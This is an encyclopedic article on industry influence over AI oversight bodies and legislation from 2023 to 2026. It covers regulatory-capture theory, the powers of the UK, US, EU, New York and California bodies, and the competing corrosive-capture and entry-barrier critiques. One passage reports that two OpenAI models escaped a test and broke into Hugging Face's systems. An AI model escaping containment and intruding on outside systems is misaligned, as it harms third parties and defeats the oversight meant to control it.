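# Industry influence over AI oversight bodies and legislation, 2023 to 2026

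## What regulatory capture means and which bodies and bills are at issue

Regulatory capture is a term from economics and political science for regulation that an industry has shaped to its own advantage at the public's expense. It has become a common charge in arguments about artificial intelligence since 2023. Over that period, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union set up bodies to test or supervise the most capable AI models, and legislatures passed their first laws on them. The companies concerned are mainly frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They lobbied on the new laws, spent money on elections, exchanged staff with government, and supplied much of the knowledge and access that outsiders need to examine a model. Some critics call this an early stage of capture, while others say it happens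 whenever officials have to learn a new technology from the people who build it, and they disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "capture" means.

### From Stigler to a stricter definition

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and then runs mainly for the industry's benefit. The state has the power to coerce, which no company has, and Stigler listed four things that companies want from it: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products or help complementary ones, and legally enforced prices. Subsidies are less attractive than they look because new firms enter to share them, while barriers to entry keep the gains with existing firms. The public loses more than the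 industry gains, but each voter loses too little to have much reason to study, say, oil import quotas, while the oil companies have strong reason to.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that political scientists had described industries manipulating their regulators as early as the 1950s. They also show that his evidence was thin. Stigler found that American states where railroads ran long hauls, and so had less to fear from trucks, allowed heavier trucks, and he attributed this to the railroads' influence. But long hauls are also typical of thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. Then, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated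 airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, which is hard to explain if industries control their regulators and want the regulation to continue.

The definition that matters for the AI debate is narrower. It says capture has occurred when an industry, through its own intent and action, has consistently or repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, whether in the law itself or in how officials apply it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) proposed this definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* because they thought scholars and journalists were diagnosing capture on little more evidence than that an industry was doing well.

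The definition includes both "law" and "application" because an industry can capture the legislature that writes a statute as well as the agency that enforces it. The words "consistently or repeatedly" exclude a single favour.

"Public interest" is the hard term to define. Some people measure it by what democratic majorities choose over time, others by adding up gains and losses as welfare economists do. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between these measures, but ask anyone who alleges capture to state an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could disprove. The difficulty arises immediately in AI, because people who want slower, more closely supervised development and people who want faster progress will disagree about whether the same amendment moved a bill toward the public interest or away from it.

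"Intent and action" means that a benefit to industry proves very little, since companies may gain from a rule through an official's mistake, through coincidence, or because the rule is good for everybody. A motive is not enough either. The US Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band was for decades a textbook case of capture, because it kept new stations off the air. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that when Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record, they found no sign that the existing broadcasters had exerted improper influence. They also found that every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had backed the decision. Carpenter and Moss concede that such a strict standard will miss some real capture, but they think wrongful diagnosis is currently the more common error.

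The term "regulated industry" is shorthand. Carpenter and Moss concentrate on business, but they allow that a labour union or an activist group could also capture regulation.

### Kinds of capture

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree and draw one line across the scale. Weak capture makes regulation less useful than it should be but still better than none. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, or with an agency fit only for complete replacement. They put this as simple arithmetic. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the value that capture destroys, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the policy worth having. Capture is strong when

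B − K − C < η.

Suppose a rule is worth 100 to the public and costs 60, and any net gain justifies it. Capture that reduces the benefit by 10 is weak because the public still gains 30, but capture that reduces it by 50 is strong because the public loses 10. The test depends only on the public's net gain, regardless of how much the industry influenced the rule, so a rule that officials wrote entirely to please companies could still count as weak capture if the public gains from it on balance.

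The US Food and Drug Administration is an example of weak capture, as one of the agencies where the Carpenter and Moss volume reports industry influence that was far from complete. Undisputed cases of strong capture are rarer. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Interior Department abolished the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, and replaced it with a new structure. Moss and Carpenter cite this as the kind of remedy that strong capture calls for. But Christopher Carrigan's chapter in the same volume attributes part of the agency's friendliness to industry to voters and elected legislators, who had given it conflicting aims.

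Capture can also take two opposite forms. Entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler had in mind, produces rules that established firms can bear but newcomers cannot. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss consider this probably the best-documented American case, but still find proof of the airlines' intent elusive. Corrosive capture weakens or prevents rules that the industry would find costly. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and thrifts they supervised. This overriding of state law by federal law is called preemption, and it is also an issue in AI regulation. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now considerably more common than entry-barrier capture. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner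 saw the same change but argued that if companies today mostly want less regulation, "capture" is no longer a useful word for what they do.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Repeal may be the right remedy for a law that exists to keep rivals out, but if companies have weakened a law, repealing it would remove the protections that remain, as those companies wanted. Much of the disagreement about AI arises because people suspect opposite kinds of capture.

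Neither kind requires a bribe. Industries can use campaign money, the revolving door (the movement of staff between government and the companies it oversees) or the threat of a lawsuit. Two subtler routes matter especially for AI. One is information capture, in which a company gains influence by controlling what regulators know or by supplying more than they can check. It is easily confused with harmless reliance on firms' knowledge. Nolan McCarty, whose model Moss and Carpenter summarise, showed that regulators of a complex industry may appear to favour it while pursuing the public interest, because they need what the firms know. He also showed that this can be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

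Cultural capture occurs when shared background, personal ties and respect for the industry's standing lead officials to sincerely believe that what suits the industry suits the public. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss note that it is a prediction, not evidence that the commission came to favor the railroads. They require claims of cultural capture to show intent and harm, like any other claim of capture.

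### Which bodies can compel a company

Two of the best-known bodies rely on developers' consent to test their models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of a government department. It tests models and publishes research, but it is not a regulator and has no statutory power to make a company hand over a model. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Both do some pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it.

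According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), President Trump assigned CAISI to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from security risks. That is an unusual task for a body that might be called an overseer, but the administration assigned it openly, which does not by itself amount to capture. The notice also credits CAISI and UK AISI with finding security problems that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed, and refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details.

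The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has by far the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, have a model taken off the market, and fine the provider. 高 (2026) goes through these powers article by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

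New York's office also has compulsory powers, though narrower ones. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places the office inside the Department of Financial Services, and the state has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The Act covers "large frontier developers," which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. DIGIT can write rules, add reporting requirements, and fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. The developers pay its running costs through a compulsory levy. The state's Attorney General can seek larger penalties in court, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act gives DIGIT no express power to test a model or order its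 withdrawal.

California's SB 53 assigns oversight to existing offices rather than a new regulator, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of safety incidents, the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year, and the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties. The law did create one new body, a consortium called CalCompute, to plan a public computing cluster.

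### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- November 2023: The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, and the US announced one of its own.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act entered into force.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the state's first frontier AI bill.
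- February and June 2025: The UK institute exchanged "Safety" for "Security" in its name, and the US institute became CAISI.
- July 2025: The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047.
- December 2025: President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, with a task force to challenge them in court. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act.
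- March 2026: Hochul signed the amendment that gave the RAISE Act its final form, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, reported.
- July 2026: Illinois enacted SB 315, joining California and New York among the states that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers.
- August 2026: The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.
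- November 2026: California's Attorney General sued OpenAI.
- December 2026: Large developers had until 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect, to register in New York.

### Where capture would show first

Very little enforcement has happened yet. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI ("GPAI"), called the office's supervision before that month very cooperative. Days before the enforcement powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). New York announced the first full-time hire at DIGIT, its AI oversight office, in September 2026, and enforcement is due to start in January (Spangler 2026, *NYS'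 new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

California has moved furthest. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated anyway and served a subpoena in late September. On 15 November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

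The usual signs of a captured agency, such as inspections that find nothing and fines that officials quietly drop, would be hard to detect because there is almost no record to search. Olney expected the railroads' regulator to become more lenient with age, and the oldest of the AI bodies is only three years old. There is a record of how the bills were drafted and the bodies designed, including which companies a bill covered before and after amendment, whether a testing body received legal powers or had to ask for access, who pays for it and who works there. If companies have captured anything so far, the evidence should appear there first. Capture of this kind would also probably last. Carpenter and Moss warn that once a legislature has tilted a statute towards an industry, other forces will find it exceedingly difficult to make its administration less favourable to that industry.

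Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elected lawmakers is less likely to meet their definition of capture than deregulation by an agency acting on its own, since voters can remove the lawmakers. Influence over AI rules is therefore hardest to call capture during the legislative process, where it is easiest to see.

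## The view that companies are weakening oversight before it takes hold

Some critics accuse AI companies of corrosive capture. They say the companies are blocking or weakening binding rules while legislatures are still drafting them and oversight bodies are still hiring. These critics include the campaign groups Public Citizen and Issue One in the United States and Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels. They also include the Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials who move between government and business, and academics led by Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin.

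Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) make the boldest causal claim, writing in *Generative Influence*, a Public Citizen report, that a surge of mostly corporate lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." They cite years of polls showing that Americans want AI regulated and a warning about human extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and note that by early 2026 Congress had still passed nothing Public Citizen considers meaningful. Branch (2025), testifying to a House committee for Public Citizen, said the only real question was whether AI would serve the public or "a narrow set of powerful corporate actors." In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, written for the Revolving Door Project, Dardari (2026) describes such hiring as another way for the industry to get its "wish list," from lax rules to lucrative contracts.

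*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites Issue One on record lobbying by big technology companies in 2024. It also cites Corporate Europe Observatory, which says documents it obtained show that technology companies won lighter safety obligations and exemptions for key AI products in Europe.

### How the argument runs

This view rests on four claims: companies have more at stake than citizens, they hold the relevant knowledge, the oversight institutions are young, and a weak rule is hard to strengthen later. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports testimony from people who work on AI policy that bears on each claim.

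A frontier developer has far more at stake in one clause of a bill than any citizen does. A think-tank expert told Wei and colleagues that a company could be "above water or underwater" depending on how an agency reads a single line of law. Public support for regulation is broad, but as Stigler argued about oil quotas, people who each lose a little rarely organise. Tanglis and O'Grady found that companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyists hired on AI issues in 2025. That imbalance is real, but the count includes anyone who listed AI among other subjects, such as lobbyists for hospitals, retailers and film companies, some of whom may want stricter rules for the firms that sell them AI. It also measures only activity, and does not show what Congress would have done with fewer lobbyists. Lobbying on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022 and Congress did not regulate AI then either,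 though few Americans had yet heard much about the subject.

The companies' knowledge of AI also gives them influence over officials. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, firms know more than officials, and a few firms control most of the resources. Officials who realise they know too little turn to those who know more, and the dominant companies have their own interests in what they teach them. According to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers rely on lobbyists partly because think tanks, nonprofit groups and universities struggle to keep up. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that debating technical details with AI companies is like arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows more statistics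 and can always produce others.

Both advantages matter more when institutions are young. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the period before a proposal exists may matter most, because it determines what the law looks like, and that the most powerful companies could be more involved then. An executive at an American advocacy group compared the AI industry to the young nuclear energy industry of the 1950s. The executive said that AI policy has few credible leaders who are independent of the industry and would not seek a job in it after working in government.

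The last step in the argument is that weak oversight persists. Grantmakers at a technology foundation cited Facebook, which let advertisers target housing ads by race. Enforcers did not understand what was happening, some rules went unenforced for as long as ten years, and each year made the lack of enforcement more normal. The example supports the claim about enforcement better than the claim about drafting, because officials failed to apply an old law to a new business. On drafting, critics can point to Carpenter and Moss's warning that a tilted statute is very hard to administer neutrally. California's record is mixed on this point, since its governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed a narrower law a year later.

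A weak rule might even do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models AI development as a game between a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first sets a minimum safety standard for one or both of them, and the builder then chooses how safe and how capable to make the system. When the regulator sets a weak standard for the specialist alone, the final product can be less safe than with no regulation. Suitable standards for both raise safety and performance. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, a company that moved the rules onto its customers could turn weak capture into strong capture. Some of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues said that companies were pushing for this kind of shift, with rules for individual uses instead of general-purpose models. But the result comes from a theoretical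 model, and nobody has shown that an actual AI law has had this effect.

Even if all four steps hold, officials may have weakened the rules for reasons of their own. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance, because they fear that a rival power will get ahead. Abiri thinks this belief is badly mistaken, but a sincere mistake by officials does not meet the definition of capture. However, companies promote the same belief. Wei and colleagues heard that corporate representatives regularly tell policymakers that regulation would cause the United States to lose an "AI arms race" with China. An official who repeats this may have learned it from a lobbyist, a defence briefing or the news.

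### What seventeen interviews found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The anonymous interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at American, British and EU think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. Their definition of capture, like Carpenter and Moss's, requires both industry influence and an outcome against the public interest.

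Wei and colleagues set out their full framework of 15 channels in the preprint. Four families of channels act directly on policymakers, and one works through people policymakers listen to.

| Family | Channels |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings; obstruction of official procedures |
| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door |
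| Information capture | Agenda-setting; selective release or withholding of information; information overload |
| Cultural capture | Shared group identity; personal networks; the industry's status |
| Indirect capture | Influence on academics, journalists, private auditors and standards bodies, or public opinion |

Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. Industry status and media capture each came up in 7, and only four experts thought donations and gifts were currently important. The experts were therefore more worried about companies shaping how policymakers understand the problem than about companies giving policymakers money or gifts.

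The experts' examples of agenda-setting included workshops at which companies tell officials which risks matter, and voluntary safety policies that later become the starting point for legislation. Their examples of academic capture included research funding and the computing power that university laboratories cannot afford. One interviewee thought that companies often did not need to change anyone's mind, because they could promote academics who already agreed with them. One example of information management was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

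Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. This is good evidence that informed people outside the industry saw the danger as corrosive capture. Yet most of them did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from their work that it was. The United States had almost no binding rules on such models at the time, so most of the experts evidently did not treat the absence of a law as proof that companies had prevented it. Public Citizen's argument comes close to making that inference.

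The interviewers showed experts a table of channels and asked which were most relevant, so the counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The study covered only harmful influence. It also predates the Senate's vote on state AI regulation and President Trump's order against state AI laws by more than a year. At the time, no interviewee thought that companies were seeking capture through the structure of government, a category in which the researchers include federal preemption of state law.

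### When safety work becomes a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025) give a more specific account of agenda-setting in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, arguing that companies can use technical safety measures to influence the law as well as to protect people. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software and copyright. "Mechanisms of avoidance" reduce the burden of existing law, for instance by placing an activity outside its terms, while "mechanisms of change" alter future law.

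Companies can use encryption to avoid privacy laws. These laws generally apply to data that identify people, so a company that encrypts the data can argue that the law no longer covers how it uses the data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encrypted records to link online advertisements to purchases in shops, and Google presented the encryption as protection for users. Yew and Judge make similar arguments about training a model across many users' devices without collecting their data centrally, and about training on artificial data.

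Yew and Judge's main example of a mechanism of change is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published voluntary frameworks in which they promise certain safeguards if such tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. The companies present the tests as rigorous in this setting, but describe the same science as immature when legislators propose binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about SB 1047 in 2024 that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early," and OpenAI had urged the US government in 2023 to help develop the "nascent" science of evaluation. Yew and Judge see a loop in which confidence in the tests supports voluntary commitments, doubts about them count against legislation, and more research sustains both the confidence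 and the doubts.

Government testing bodies can become part of this loop. Yew and Judge note that UK AISI often does not publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them, and they worry that such a body could reassure the public about a system the companies run. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, while large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, a bill that covered only a narrow class of models. AI Now reads the agreements as a sign that industry-centred expertise was leading policy.

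The two positions can be consistent, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's decision about its own product but too unsettled to write into a statute. But in a field that changes this quickly, some tests will always be immature, so a company could object to one binding rule after another on these grounds while sincerely supporting regulation in principle.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people or that the companies are insincere. Their evidence is largely public statements and submissions, which show that companies made the argument but not that it changed a law. Their strongest evidence of such a change concerns open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave it outside the AI Act, and the final Act exempts much of it, though the exemption might have passed without Google's request.

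### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to quantify the phenomenon. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and the team used these discussions and earlier research to list 27 patterns of capture. The patterns fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through markets, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

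The team then applied the list to 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection its researchers had assembled. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and then agreed on its labels. They recorded 249 instances of capture. The most common type was influence over public debate, followed by evasion of the law, meaning breaches or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

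The numbers cannot support such a strong conclusion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, so how often a pattern appeared depended heavily on who had chosen the articles. The Reuters set is also skewed, because the researchers searched around events at which governments and companies were openly arguing about regulation. Articles from those weeks will contain many attempts at influence and accusations of it, whether or not anyone succeeded.

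The labels also required much judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They settled disagreements by discussion, which is a recognised method, but the total of 249 therefore reflects what the team agreed to call capture. The team included any case in which officials adopted the industry's framing of an issue and dismissed other framings. This label could apply to an official who had weighed the arguments and sincerely agreed with the companies. The team also counted breaches of copyright and privacy law. A company does not capture a regulator just by breaking a law, although a regulator that repeatedly let it do so might be captured.

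Birhane and colleagues' study also has no comparison group. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained no capture by the team's standards, but nobody can say whether that is unusual without the same exercise for banking, medicines or farming. The team did not code lobbying by charities and unions, or record whether a company got what it wanted. They say their results do not address effects on regulation, and in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* they accept that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power. Their list is more useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for in the history of a particular bill, where successive drafts can show whether the text changed after a company asked for a change.

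## The view that safety rules protect the leading companies from rivals

Other critics fear entry-barrier capture. They think the leading developers play up the dangers of AI so that governments will adopt rules too expensive for newcomers to follow. Many of these critics are technology investors or developers of open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Their first target was a proposal from OpenAI.

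### Altman's licence and the reaction to it

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and give it the power to revoke licences. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself, and independent experts would audit the results (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

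At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also favoured licensing, warned that an agency could achieve little for safety and still "keep out the little players" with burdens that only big companies could carry. Altman raised the same danger and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while the law left room for startups, researchers and open-source projects. He thought a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to set, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred one based on what a model can do, such as help someone create a new biological agent. But when Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman saw dangers in having only a few companies at the leading edge and also benefits, because regulators would have fewer to watch.

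In a June 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, co-founder Marc Andreessen applied an economists' story about Prohibition to AI. In the story, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen wrote that AI's Baptists sincerely fear the technology, while its bootleggers expect to profit from restrictions on it. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger. Fortune (2023) reported that he said the next month that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel," in which an AI business would need "fleets of lawyers."

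His main precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking reform, after which the largest banks grew larger. McCune (2025) adds in *The Precautionary Empire*, also written for Andreessen Horowitz, that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since. The number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, however, which weakens the precedent. Neither essay estimates how many of the later closures the Act caused.

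In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its models openly, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry," according to Futurism. Critics of OpenAI could already point to remarks by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, that Fortune (2023) had quoted in September. Sutskever called open-sourcing very powerful AI "a bad idea" but said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side."

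### How a fixed cost can keep rivals out

The protection would come from compliance costs that do not grow with the size of the company. A developer may need much the same lawyers, security staff and outside auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If a rule costs every company it covers a hypothetical $10 million a year, it takes the largest share of revenue from the company with the least revenue.

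| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Burden if the rule covers everyone | 0.05% | 25% |
| Burden if the rule exempts revenue below $500 million | 0.05% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the small developer pays 500 times as large a share of its revenue as the large one does, and may have to close. The cost is negligible for the large developer, which might support the rule for that reason alone. With the exemption, the rule slightly favours the small developer.

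A $500 million revenue threshold does not remove the problem, because a company that passes it takes on the full cost of compliance at once. A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million adds $2 million in sales and $10 million in compliance costs. Those costs equal about 2% of its revenue, 40 times the large developer's share. Most growing companies can bear that, but some might stay below the threshold for a while or sell themselves to a larger rival.

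### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature," according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

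Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei defended Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 on the grounds that Congress had made little progress on a national law and that the California law applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Decoder reported. He had anticipated the accusation when Anthropic endorsed the bill, telling KQED, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition."

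Sacks and Amodei argued again in August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House post. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange. Gavin Baker, an investor, had criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied in a post that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, by exempting companies with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval while China pressed ahead.

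Sacks accuses Anthropic of exaggerating the risks of AI in order to burden its rivals. He inferred that motive from the company's public positions, which are consistent with wanting protection from competitors but also with believing its own warnings. The exemptions are easier to explain if the company believes its warnings.

### The charge against philanthropies

Andreessen also applied the bootlegger label to people who earn a living by studying AI risk. He wrote that they "are paid to be doomers" by wealthy donors, who until recently had included Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. McCune wrote that "large philanthropic networks," along with older companies that gain from weaker competition, fund groups that invoke doomsday scenarios when shaping bills and testifying to Congress.

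Some critics also object to foundations paying for government staff. An academic told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no public funding or need money from a third party. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has long worked on catastrophic risks from AI, was a major early funder of the institute. Critics say such fellows bring the foundation's priorities into the offices that write the rules. Supporters answer that Congress is short of technical staff and that the fellows work for the officials who host them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation, the opposite of what the critics expect.

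A foundation that sells no AI gains nothing from a barrier to entry, so the charge needs a link to a company that does. One possible link is Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money and who was an early investor in Anthropic. His investment is a reason to disclose and examine the foundation's role, but it does not show that the foundation paid for staff to protect that investment. Andreessen's test is also too broad because it treats a salary as evidence of bad faith, which would make Andreessen Horowitz's own policy staff bootleggers as well.

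### Ball's argument against a central regulator

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion but starts from public choice economics, which treats a regulator as a group of people with their own incentives and studies what they are likely to do, whatever the law intends. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later took a post at OpenAI, accepts that companies can capture a regulator without corruption, especially in a complex technical field.

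Yet Ball thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more about other groups that stand to lose from AI, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies. A central regulator with broad powers would give them one place to press for restrictions. They might, for example, persuade it to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball accepts that these groups have a right to argue their case, but says elected legislators should settle such conflicts in the open.

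Ball proposes instead that the government authorise and oversee competing private regulators. Developers could choose to join one, and in return would receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This would weaken the hold of any single agency, but regulators that compete for developers have a reason to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this. Frontier developers would also value the protection from lawsuits highly, so a critic of corrosive capture could object to Ball's scheme as strongly as Ball objects to a central agency.

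*Law Proofing the Future* recommends that legislatures mostly leave AI to courts, which would apply existing law on fraud, contracts and injury case by case. That would give large companies fewer new statutes to shape. But much of the law would then apply only after someone had been harmed, which would do little to reassure people worried about a catastrophe.

### How well the view fits the record

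The licensing agency Altman proposed was never created, so there was no federal licensing barrier to protect OpenAI from rivals. The state laws that passed require no licence and exempt most newcomers. McCune warned that SB 1047 would have hit hobbyists as hard as technology giants, but only under "some versions of the bill." The amended bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

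The companies' lobbying also fits poorly with the view that they wanted protection. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, and a year earlier it had asked California to soften SB 1047 before giving it hesitant support. By May 2025 Altman was asking senators for regulation that "does not slow us down," as Fortune (2025) reported. That August, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Governor Newsom urging him not to pass rules that might drive AI startups out of California, according to AINews. The letter did not name SB 53, but the bill was then before the legislature and exempted almost every startup. OpenAI's own use of the entry-barrier argument is good evidence that it did not see state laws as useful protection. It is weaker evidence of how the company saw a federal licence, which would be a much higher barrier.

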